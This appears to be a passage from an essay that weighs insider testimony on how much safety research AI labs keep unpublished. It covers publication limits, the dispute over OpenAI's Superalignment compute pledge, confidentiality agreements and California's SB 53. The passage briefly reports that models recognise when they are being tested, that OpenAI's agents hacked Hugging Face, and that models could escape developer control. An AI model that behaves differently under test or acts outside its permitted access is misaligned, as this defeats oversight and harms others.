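The other two worked at Anthropic. In late 2023 a prominent member of its technical staff said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, but that it didn't publish everything. In 2025 a lead researcher said staff were "generally very free to publish things", and that teams often weighed how useful a result would be to others against the effort of writing it up.

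These two accounts match Chris Olah's public statement in 2023 that Anthropic decides difficult cases individually. They don't support the unqualified claim Daniela Amodei and Nick Joseph made on podcasts that Anthropic publishes its safety research. It is reassuring that private remarks, which had little advertising value, were so favourable to the company. But both people still worked there and presumably liked it, and the author may have known them through the small community of AI safety researchers, where many people are friendly to Anthropic.

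### DeepMind's embargo

The best-sourced staff account of restrictions on publishing is the Financial Times report of April 2025 on Google DeepMind's six-month embargo and extra approvals. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the changes were meant to protect the company's edge in AI.

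Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to the scientists, the withheld work also included research in which Google's own models performed worse and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Protecting Google's commercial position easily explains withholding the unflattering results about Google. Withholding the results about OpenAI is more surprising, because a company might be expected to advertise a rival's weaknesses. Perhaps DeepMind wanted to avoid a public fight in which each lab attacked the other's products.

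Most of this concerns AI research in general, and much of what DeepMind delayed was probably not safety work. But former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had become especially cautious about papers that made Gemini, Google's main model, look less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4. A test showing that one model is easier to misuse than another is safety work, and customers would want to see the result.

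There were seven of these scientists, and unlike anonymous forum posters, they had to convince reporters of who they were, so it is hard to believe that the rules didn't exist. But they may have been unusually unhappy. One former research scientist complained that DeepMind now cared more about products and less about "getting research results out for the general public good", and someone who missed the old culture would be more likely to talk to a newspaper than someone who had no trouble with the new rules.

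An embargo also complicates any statement about how much is unpublished. If DeepMind finished 20 papers a year that fell under the six-month rule, about ten would be complete but not public at any moment, and a scientist could truthfully describe a pile of finished research that outsiders haven't seen. Under the rule, results stay unpublished for good only if researchers give up or the company refuses permission after the six months.

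### Policy and economics at OpenAI

Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board for about six years on preparing for AI that rivals human abilities. He left in October 2024, partly because of limits on what he could publish. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that so many people reviewed OpenAI's output, from so many angles, that it had become hard for him to publish on all the topics important to him. Business Insider reported that he told readers "the constraints have become too much," though he thought some constraints were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules.

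Brundage's complaint is more persuasive because he knew the rules better than any other speaker here and was fair to the company. But he was describing topics he couldn't write about as he wished, which is different from having finished papers that went unpublished. He also gave lack of time as a reason for leaving, so some of the research he had in mind may have existed only as plans.

A similar dispute arose in OpenAI's economic research team in 2025. The economist Tom Cunningham left the company in September after growing frustrated with limits on publishing. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) takes this account from a WIRED report, whose sources also said at least one other team member had left in recent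 months. Anonymous insiders told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about economic harms such as job losses, and preferred to publish good news, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal Slack message that his view on hard subjects was "not that we shouldn't talk about them". However, he said OpenAI was "not just a research institution" but also the company putting AI into the world, so people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes". Rob Friedlander, a spokesman, publicly denied that OpenAI had suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist the year before.

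Cunningham and Kwon were both writing to colleagues, who could have noticed a false statement more easily than the public could. Their messages also disagree less than they first seem to. Kwon explained why a company in OpenAI's position should treat its research differently from a university, which is more or less what Cunningham was objecting to, and he didn't say that the team was free to publish whatever it found. Friedlander's reply doesn't address that objection, because a company can hire more economists and still withhold some of their findings.

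Job losses are not a safety problem in the sense used so far, so the dispute isn't evidence of more unpublished safety work. But it does fit the other accounts from OpenAI. The complaints about publishing come mostly from people who study policy and economics, while Gao and the former technical employee who talked about Superalignment described a good deal of freedom. Papers about unemployment or regulation often address whether OpenAI should have released a product, which papers about training methods rarely do. Adler, whose work was partly technical, is an exception, and the sample is tiny. But if the pattern is real, technical papers on catastrophic risk would be among the less obstructed kinds of work, and the larger gaps would be in what OpenAI publishes about its effects on society.

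### Statements from 2026

Nobody seems to have made a statement in 2026 as direct as French-Owen's. The closest is an open letter from Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers called a pretext. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that their letter asked the company to keep supporting open dialogue between its safety researchers and outside ones, and warned that the firings were having a chilling effect on former colleagues.

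The researchers revealed some of OpenAI's unpublished safety work but did not say what share of it goes unpublished. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that summer. They also told the Wall Street Journal, whose article the Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that they had raised concerns inside the company about possible new model designs, which they feared would speed up progress while making models harder to understand or control. Such internal warnings matter a great deal for safety, and a count of research papers would miss them.

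The same article reports that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share from a pilot in which outside researchers assessed the company's safety systems. METR had seen the material, and its staff had no jobs at OpenAI to protect. Its statement shows that some safety findings are unavailable to the public, but not how many or how serious they are.

OpenAI's research leaders answered the letter on 9 October. In a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, they wrote that they invested "significant resources" in monitorability, people's ability to follow what a model is doing and why. As evidence, they listed published work, including a paper, a set of open tests and posts on the company's alignment blog. Anyone can read those, so this part of the reply is better evidence than most of what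 leaders say. But "significant resources" also covers whatever OpenAI spends on unpublished work, and outsiders cannot quantify it.

If the three are right about a chilling effect, fewer OpenAI staff will now do what Gao did in 2025. A lack of complaints from inside the company would then be weaker evidence than it used to be.

### Why these accounts don't add up to a share

Unpublished safety work almost certainly exists. French-Owen, a contented former engineer, reported it, and so did Gao, who thinks OpenAI does too little work on catastrophic risk to have a large unpublished archive. OpenAI has more or less conceded the point. *Hello World*, the opening post of its alignment blog, invites readers to treat the blog as a lab notebook and promises work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published", including ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper. The blog also gives French-Owen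 some of what he asked for, so his claim that "most" work goes unpublished may describe 2025 better than the present.

Articles on the subject often repeat the same testimony, so counting them overstates the number of witnesses. *On closed-door AI safety research* draws on French-Owen's post, Gao and Adler's exchange, and the Financial Times report, and only its interviews are new. Arike, who started the LessWrong thread, commented on a draft of the essay. Press coverage of Cunningham's departure repeated Brundage's complaint from the year before. When the phrase "isn't published" appears in several places, it probably comes from French-Owen each time.

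The speakers are also far from a random sample of staff. People who have no trouble publishing seldom write about it, which would make obstacles look more common than they are. But some of those with the worst experiences may be bound by confidentiality or afraid for their jobs, which would make obstacles look rarer. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger. Even a random sample would be limited because most employees know only their own part of the company, as French-Owen admitted about himself.

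The best estimate would probably come from the labs' publication reviews. DeepMind requires approvals, Anthropic says it has a formal procedure for difficult cases, and OpenAI has had written rules that Brundage helped to draft. Someone who ran one of these reviews could say how many safety papers staff submitted in a year, and how many the company approved, delayed or refused. None of the people quoted above has given such numbers. The numbers would still leave out work that nobody tried to publish, which includes most of the practical work if Gao and French-Owen are right.

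## What departing researchers say about resources and priorities

Researchers who leave a lab in dispute talk about how many people worked on safety, how much computing power those people got, and what the leaders cared about. They rarely say much about what the lab publishes. Their accounts are still evidence about unpublished work, because no lab can run a large secret research programme without staff and chips.

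### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-documented dispute of this kind began with OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team. OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023, with the goal of learning how to control superintelligent AI within four years. Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, led the team. In their announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

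The pledge impressed outsiders. The blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted on the index page *Jan Leike*, took it as strong evidence that OpenAI cared about alignment, because this was "more resources than would be worth spending on a posture". *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a blog post otherwise deeply sceptical of the plan, welcomes "a real and meaningful commitment". Both judgements assumed that OpenAI would spend what it had promised, though it had not yet spent any of it when it announced the pledge.

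The pledge was also narrower than some people thought. It covered only 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours told listeners that OpenAI would give "over 20% of their computational resources" to a project under Leike. If the company's total compute grew fivefold over the four years, the promised amount would shrink to 4% of it. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not just to one team. It called Superalignment its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike first said that the compute would go "to this effort" and then immediately rephrased it as the effort of aligning superintelligence.

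### A team short of chips

Ten months later, Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike explained his departure on X on 17 May 2024, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months (CNN, 2024). He said the team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder to do, but he gave no figures.

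Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six anonymous people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said that OpenAI had never kept the promise. They said the team received far less than 20% in the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but the sources said that leaders routinely refused the team's requests. They named Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, as the executive who passed on the refusals. Neither he nor OpenAI replied to Fortune.

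The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already answered Leike on X. They thanked him and said that OpenAI needed to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized rigorous testing of models under development more than theoretical approaches to making future models safe. In Kahn's account of the reply, they did not dispute that the team was short of chips or say how much compute it had received.

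### Why this dispute could have been settled

Departing researchers mostly accuse a lab of having the wrong priorities, and the lab can always reply that it takes safety seriously. In this case, OpenAI had publicly promised a specific amount of resources before any dispute arose, so in principle someone could have checked whether it provided them.

In practice OpenAI had left the amount vague. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how to calculate the 20%, and listed three possible readings. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with the bulk in the fourth year. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023. The numbers of chips would then be:

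| Reading | Each of the first three years | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% each year | 500 | 500 |
| 1% or 2% at first, the bulk at the end | 100 to 200 | 1,400 to 1,700 |

A team with 150 chips in its first year would have been far short on the first two readings and on schedule on the third. On the third reading, nobody could have proved before 2027 that OpenAI had broken its word. But refusing the team's requests and then disbanding it would be odd if OpenAI planned to provide much more compute in the final year.

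In its 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI described the promise as at least 20% of computing power for safety work across the whole company, which made the question harder to answer. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI had said the Superalignment team's work was in addition to existing work on the safety of ChatGPT and on misuse and bias. A company could meet the letter's version of the promise by spending heavily on product filters and pre-release tests, even if it spent almost nothing on superintelligence and so broke the promise in the announcement.

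An auditor checking whether OpenAI kept its pledge would have needed four records: the total compute OpenAI had secured on 5 July 2023, each team's quarterly allocation, logs showing which projects used the chips, and a written rule for converting 20% into a yearly amount. The first two almost certainly existed, since OpenAI bought the chips and budgeted them every quarter. The logs would have mattered because other teams' work on superintelligence also counted towards the pledge. If Kahn's source is right, nobody had written the rule, so an auditor could have determined how much compute the team got but not whether that amount met the pledge.

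The quarterly figures would also have resolved a smaller disagreement about the timing of the shortage. Five of Kahn's sources said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while another said it had plagued the team from the start.

If these accounts are right, the Superalignment team can't have had many unpublished experiments that needed a lot of compute, though it may have had plenty of small ones. The accounts cover only part of OpenAI's safety work, since TIME described Superalignment as the most ambitious of the company's three safety teams. Altman and Brockman's answer suggests that the total amount of unpublished safety work could have grown, because testing models before release produces a lot of work that never becomes a paper.

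### Kokotajlo's count of safety staff

Three months after Leike left, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 OpenAI staff had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that only about 16 remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024.

Outsiders can partly check Kokotajlo's claim that a group of 30 had shrunk to 16. Goldman names eight researchers who had left, in addition to Sutskever and Leike. Counting Kokotajlo, that makes 11 of the 14 departures he described, if all of them belonged to his original 30. The figure of 30 is harder to confirm because it depends on whom he counted. He had also left four months before the interview, so he must have relied at least partly on former colleagues for the figure of 16.

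Thirty people were about 3% of OpenAI's thousand or so employees that spring. That fits Gao's later remark that there wasn't much research on existential risk there, and it leaves little room for a big hidden programme. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with 12 papers relevant to extreme risks in 2024. If Kokotajlo's 30 wrote all of them, they produced one paper for every two or three people and had little time for much else. People outside the group probably wrote some of the papers, so the group may have had more spare time than this suggests.

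Kokotajlo, however, described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was fit to publish. The company could have been doing less of this research while also withholding a larger share of it. Some of the remaining staff had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. That work continued, but outsiders could no longer find it by looking for a team name.

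He said he couldn't speak for everyone who had resigned, and only suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it. He also said he had no access to what went on behind the scenes when Altman returned. His headcount doesn't depend on either point. OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record, but didn't offer a different count.

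### Brundage and Adler

Brundage, who left OpenAI partly over limits on what he could publish, later used his inside knowledge to dispute the company's account of its own past. In March 2025 OpenAI published a post about its approach to safety. The post attributed the company's caution in 2019 over GPT-2, an early language model it had at first withheld, to a mistaken belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brundage praised most of the post but said none of the caution over GPT-2 had rested on that belief. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned, an approach he considered entirely consistent with its current philosophy.

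Anyone can confirm that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, but its reasons for doing so were discussed inside the company, and Brundage was closely involved. Such discussions are a kind of safety work that rarely leaves a public record, and the two accounts of this one conflict. Brundage had no obvious reason to invent his account, although he helped make the decision and may have wanted to defend it. He also said that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would "just keep shipping" unless danger was imminent. That was his interpretation of the post, and other readers could judge it as well as he could.

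Steven Adler said much less about the past when he announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, quotes him as calling the race to build AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development and that no lab had a solution to alignment. Like Pachocki, he could know that last point first-hand only about OpenAI. His other statements were opinions about the future, and they provide little evidence of how much safety work OpenAI was doing.

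Adler knew far more than he said in this farewell statement. He had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, according to the introduction to a *Scaling Laws* podcast on the state of AI testing (Frazier and Adler, 2025). A person in that job sees which tests a company ran, which it skipped, and what the results were before they were summarised for the public. His later calls for OpenAI to show evidence for its safety claims are therefore more informative than his farewell. They don't establish that OpenAI has no such evidence, but Adler knows what sort of records such a company keeps and evidently thinks it could publish more of them. OpenAI could do so without asking anyone to trust either side.

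### Departures in 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that more researchers left in February 2026, when people whose job was to build safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic quit publicly within about a week. One safety researcher who left Anthropic that year to write poetry warned that the world was in danger, according to the Greek outlet Reporter, which relays a Wall Street Journal article. The warning may well be sincere, but it doesn't show whether the guardrails worked or how many people were still building them.

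Several senior people left OpenAI that summer, and the coverage gives no public explanation. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, Joshua Achiam, who had led mission alignment, Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused some of its work. He may be right, but he didn't say why these four left, and people also leave because they are tired or have a better offer. Heidecke in particular probably knew more about OpenAI's unpublished safety work than most of the company's public critics.

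Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September got far more attention. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of data. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his central charge that "neither company is acting responsibly." *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

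Much of what Coxon wrote was a forecast, including his claim that the labs were racing towards AI systems that would improve themselves. But he also reported things he had seen and heard:

- Executives and senior researchers sounded more measured in the press than in conversation. He wrote, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports, "I hear the same people express fear privately."
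- Many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks to civilisation, whereas people at Anthropic understood them well but felt they had to get there first. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries this part of his thread in Turkish.
- Models now notice when researchers are testing them, which he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

The last of these matters most to anyone reading a lab's test results, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Other researchers could confirm or deny it.

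His direct testimony about Anthropic's safety work was fairly favourable. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that pressure to race would lead it to "skip steps in the oversight process". According to Reporter, he had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and found its efforts sincere. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, writes that he "publicly blasted" Anthropic's safety practices, which is stronger criticism than he gave Mills. His complaint was that no company could safely build such systems under competition, however hard its safety staff worked. That could be true whether Anthropic had a lot of good unpublished safety work or very little. He had been there four months and did not work on safety himself.

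### Does giving something up make a leaver more credible?

People often trust researchers who leave because leaving meant giving something up. Coxon is the clearest recent example. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their equity becomes theirs to keep, and he left two months short of that. He told Mills that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This counters a common suspicion that warnings about dangerous AI are really advertising. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but that gave him a reason to keep quiet, since he had attacked that company too.

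A sacrifice is good evidence that someone means what they say, but it doesn't show how much they know. Coxon's loss makes it hard to believe he was faking his fear, but he could still be wrong about what AI will do by the end of the decade. A sacrifice is stronger evidence when the speaker is reporting something they saw, because the main worry then is that they might be lying. If Leike lost something by speaking, that would strengthen his claim that his team lacked chips more than it would strengthen any prediction about superintelligence.

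It also matters whether a researcher gave up money to leave or to speak. Coxon would have lost his Anthropic equity even if he had left silently, so his loss is evidence that he was serious about leaving. It supports his public statement only because the statement explains that decision. Kokotajlo was prepared to forfeit his OpenAI equity for the freedom to criticise the company, so his sacrifice bears directly on what he said. Many other departing researchers gave up less. Mills observes that researchers who resigned from other labs over safety had worked there for years and presumably kept their stock.

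Some departing researchers gained something by speaking out. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views within days, and a person can want an audience as much as money. He doesn't seem to have expected one that large, and he said he was leaving the industry. A critic with a new organisation or a book to promote has more reason to speak dramatically.

### The case against leavers

One objection to departing researchers' testimony is that discontented people are the ones who leave. This is a good reason not to treat their mood as typical. If 14 of 30 safety researchers resign, the 14 probably think worse of the company than the 16 who stay, and reporters mostly hear from the 14. But it's a poor reason to doubt a specific fact they report. Whether the leaders refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips doesn't depend on what the person reporting it thought of them.

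Departing researchers also join competitors. Leike went to Anthropic in 2024, where stories about neglect at OpenAI help with recruiting. But a researcher who couldn't get chips at one lab would naturally move to another that offered them, so his move would be unsurprising whether his complaint was true or exaggerated. The move is therefore weak evidence either way, and the independent sources who backed him are better evidence. They were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or equity, which makes them harder to assess but also suggests that at least some of them hadn't left.

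The strongest objection is that few departing staff see other teams' work. Leike knew his own team's budget, but it is unclear how much he knew about the other two safety teams. Coxon trained models, and Kokotajlo worked on governance. None of the three was in a position to list a lab's unpublished safety projects, and none claimed to be. Adler and Heidecke were better placed to do so, but the coverage of their exits contains almost nothing specific about the work.

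Praise from departing researchers needs scrutiny too. When Sutskever left OpenAI, he said he was confident that it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". In the forum thread *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI*, one reader doubted that such messages were very informative, since people who part ways have reasons to say nice things about each other. Another replied that he could have said different nice things and left out safety. That's a fair point, but Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had had no access to the Superalignment team's work since the previous November, so his praise was probably not based on knowing how its research was going. Kokotajlo's milder praise is easier to accept because it came alongside criticism. He said he had learned useful things at OpenAI and probably made a positive difference there, but wished he had left sooner.

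Statements from current staff help show whether only discontented employees hold these views. Hubinger, who admitted in response to Coxon's resignation that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence, wrote that Coxon was "correct" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Curi reports that several other Anthropic staff endorsed Coxon's concerns. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition called "pacing the frontier". OpenAI staff told Curi that they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Brockman also dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI's spokesperson said its policy was ultimately driven by how quickly its technology was advancing.

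Those who stayed shared much of the leavers' worry about where the industry is going. Their endorsements are very little help in working out how many chips or people any safety team had, because a petition about the pace of development doesn't need such figures. Curi also explains why some of them could be so outspoken. The best researchers are so scarce that companies have offered them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an employer will tolerate a lot from someone it can't replace. The people who build filters and run tests before a launch are probably less protected, and they do much of the safety work that never gets published.

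## Confidentiality agreements, dismissals and legal protection for speakers

People who join a frontier lab normally sign a confidentiality agreement, and some have had to accept further restrictions when they left. These agreements rarely silence insiders completely, but they limit what insiders can say, so outsiders who ignore them will misread both the complaints and the praise they hear.

### Two kinds of agreement

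A non-disclosure agreement forbids people from revealing a company's confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids them from criticising the company, even with public facts. Suppose a researcher thinks her old lab neglects safety because it secretly cancelled two of its five safety projects. Under a non-disclosure agreement, she can say that the lab neglects safety but can't mention the cancelled projects. Under a non-disparagement agreement, she can't make the complaint, even if a newspaper has already reported the cancellations.

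Non-disclosure agreements make testimony vague, and they affect a lab's admirers as much as its critics. A researcher who believes that her lab has an excellent unpublished method for monitoring its models can't describe the method or give the results, so she can only offer an assurance. When OpenAI's leaders defended their record in October 2026, they could choose to release something, but an ordinary employee defending the lab on a forum can't. It is unfair to treat a defender's vagueness as a sign that there is nothing behind it, as critics sometimes do, because an honest employee with a lot of good work to point to would have to be just as vague.

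Non-disparagement agreements make testimony one-sided. If ten researchers leave a lab, five impressed by its safety work and five appalled, and all ten sign, outsiders may hear five compliments and no complaints. Outsiders can allow for this if they know about the agreement, but if it is secret, they will probably conclude that the researchers left happy.

Speakers can help readers weigh their testimony by disclosing which agreements they have signed. In an online discussion of Anthropic's policy on reporting breaches of its safety rules, an employee who vouched for the policy added that they had not signed a non-disparagement agreement. The employee still had a salary to protect, but no contract barred them from criticizing the company.

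### OpenAI's exit papers

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign exit agreements with a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, which could be worth millions of dollars. The agreements also barred signers from revealing that the clause existed.

Outsiders therefore had no good way to interpret what former OpenAI staff said, or their silence. William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why. He might have had a grievance he couldn't mention, or just wanted privacy.

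Kokotajlo, who left that April, refused to sign. He estimated that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal left him free to say that he had lost confidence in OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. But a non-disclosure agreement still barred him from publishing the internal documents or conversations that had shaped his opinion.

Vox reported on OpenAI's exit papers in May 2024. Altman partly acknowledged the problem and promised to fix it, but at first he only invited former employees to contact him privately, which was awkward for anyone who wanted to criticise him. OpenAI then dropped the threat to vested equity and released former staff from the non-disparagement clause, except where it was mutual. The Information reports that the policy is gone, and that whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets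 regulator, to investigate it.

The reversal may have spared Kokotajlo the loss, but his refusal is still nearly as good as evidence of his sincerity, because he refused before he could know that the company would back down. Praise or silence from others who left OpenAI before the reversal is weak evidence of what they thought, while criticism is stronger because it was risky.

### The "right to warn" letter

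On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, often called the "right to warn" letter. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns about AI risks. Kokotajlo helped organise the letter. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. OpenAI also set up an anonymous hotline for staff.

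Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) pointed out how little the letter's signers had alleged. In the accompanying New York Times article, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer thought the letter offered a possible explanation, which was that the signers' agreements forbade them to say more.

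That explanation is plausible, but it would fit almost any thin allegation. People with only general worries would write a similar letter to people with serious evidence they couldn't reveal. Two months later, Kokotajlo gave Fortune a count of OpenAI's remaining safety staff, which suggests he knew more than he had said in June.

Confidentiality also can't explain everything that was missing. Platformer complained that such letters contain little about what safe development would look like in practice. The signers could have described that without breaking any agreement, because a proposal for better testing needn't contain a company secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that April for alleged leaking, published a 165-page paper on superintelligence the same day as the letter, so a former employee could evidently say a lot about the subject without OpenAI's files.

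### Agreements and policies at other labs

Anthropic also had non-disparagement agreements, on milder terms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had never tied them to vested equity but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had been removing them since June and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He conceded that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could reveal that they had signed. Praise from people who took severance from Anthropic before mid-2024 therefore needs some of the same caution as praise from former OpenAI employees, although those who left Anthropic had less to lose by refusing to sign.

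Outsiders know less about the contracts at other labs. The nearest thing to a comparison is a set of scores for eight companies in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Three companies scored 7 or 10 on whether they explicitly state that neither kind of agreement can prevent safety-related whistleblowing, and the other five scored zero. Three scored 10 on protecting staff who go responsibly to the media after internal and official channels have failed, and five scored zero.

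A zero may mean only that a company has kept its policy private. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has campaigned for labs to publish these policies. The Information reports that one unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Anthropic was the next to prepare one, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The 12 January version of OpenAI's policy, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), has a separate category for AI safety concerns and tells staff who aren't sure whether something counts as misconduct to report it anyway. Anthropic had no public policy when the Future of Life Institute compared the labs in November 2025. Anthropic published one the next month, but AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*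 (2025) calls it partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the responsible scaling policy.

AIWI's *AI Companies*, a table of six labs, lists only OpenAI's reporting policy as public, so it is either out of date or doesn't count Anthropic's. It marks all six as failing to disclose the outcomes of staff complaints. An OpenAI researcher who thinks the company does too little safety research can report this internally under the published policy, but outsiders wouldn't learn of the report.

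### What California's law protects

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the most specific law on AI whistleblowers in the United States. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to those that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The law gives its widest protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them, or use a contract to stop them, if they report either of two things:

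- that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk
- that the company has broken the transparency rules in SB 53

They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to prove it. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

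California's older whistleblower law gives other employees narrower protection, covering reports of illegal conduct. Neither that law nor SB 53 protects contractors, whom labs often hire to test models. An earlier version of SB 53 did protect them, but legislators removed that provision, according to a California Assembly analysis.

SB 53 protects reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists, outside researchers or the public. If OpenAI brought back its 2024 exit papers, SB 53 would stop the company from using them to block a covered employee's report to the Attorney General, but not from using them against a critical blog post.

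The public also might not learn what a whistleblower had reported, because covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary, but it may contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

The penalties for retaliation may not deter a rich company. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the fine is at most $10,000 per violation. An employee who sues has better prospects, because once they show that protected reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

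### Would the law protect "there is little research behind this claim"?

Suppose an executive says that the lab has a big unpublished programme on controlling superintelligence, and a safety researcher there knows that only a few people work on it. The researcher's best protection comes from a provision that bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The Institute for Law & AI argues that employees who report such statements to the government now have legal protection, and that they could not previously correct their employers' claims about safety frameworks in this way.

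How well this works depends on what the company had claimed. On a plain reading of the law, reports to the Attorney General might fare as follows:

| What the employee reports | Does SB 53 protect the report? |
|---|---|
| "The company said it ran a test for catastrophic risk. It didn't." | Very probably |
| "The company said that 200 people work on controlling superintelligence. There are six." | Probably, if the difference is material |
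| "The company said it does a lot of secret safety research. I don't think it's a lot." | Doubtful, because "a lot" is hard to prove false |
| "We do very little safety research." (The company never claimed otherwise.) | Probably not, unless the employee can link the shortage to a specific and substantial danger |

A company is free to do almost no safety research if it follows its published framework and doesn't misrepresent how much it does. SB 53 therefore protects an employee who corrects a false claim much better than one who only describes a neglected programme. A court might also have to decide whether an executive's remark on a podcast counts as a statement by the company.

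SB 53 protects employees only when they talk to the recipients it lists. If Leo Gao had been wrong to think he could safely write on LessWrong that OpenAI does little research on existential risk, the law would not have helped him. SB 53 therefore doesn't protect the testimony most useful to outsiders, which is what employees tell them directly.

### Federal proposals and European rules

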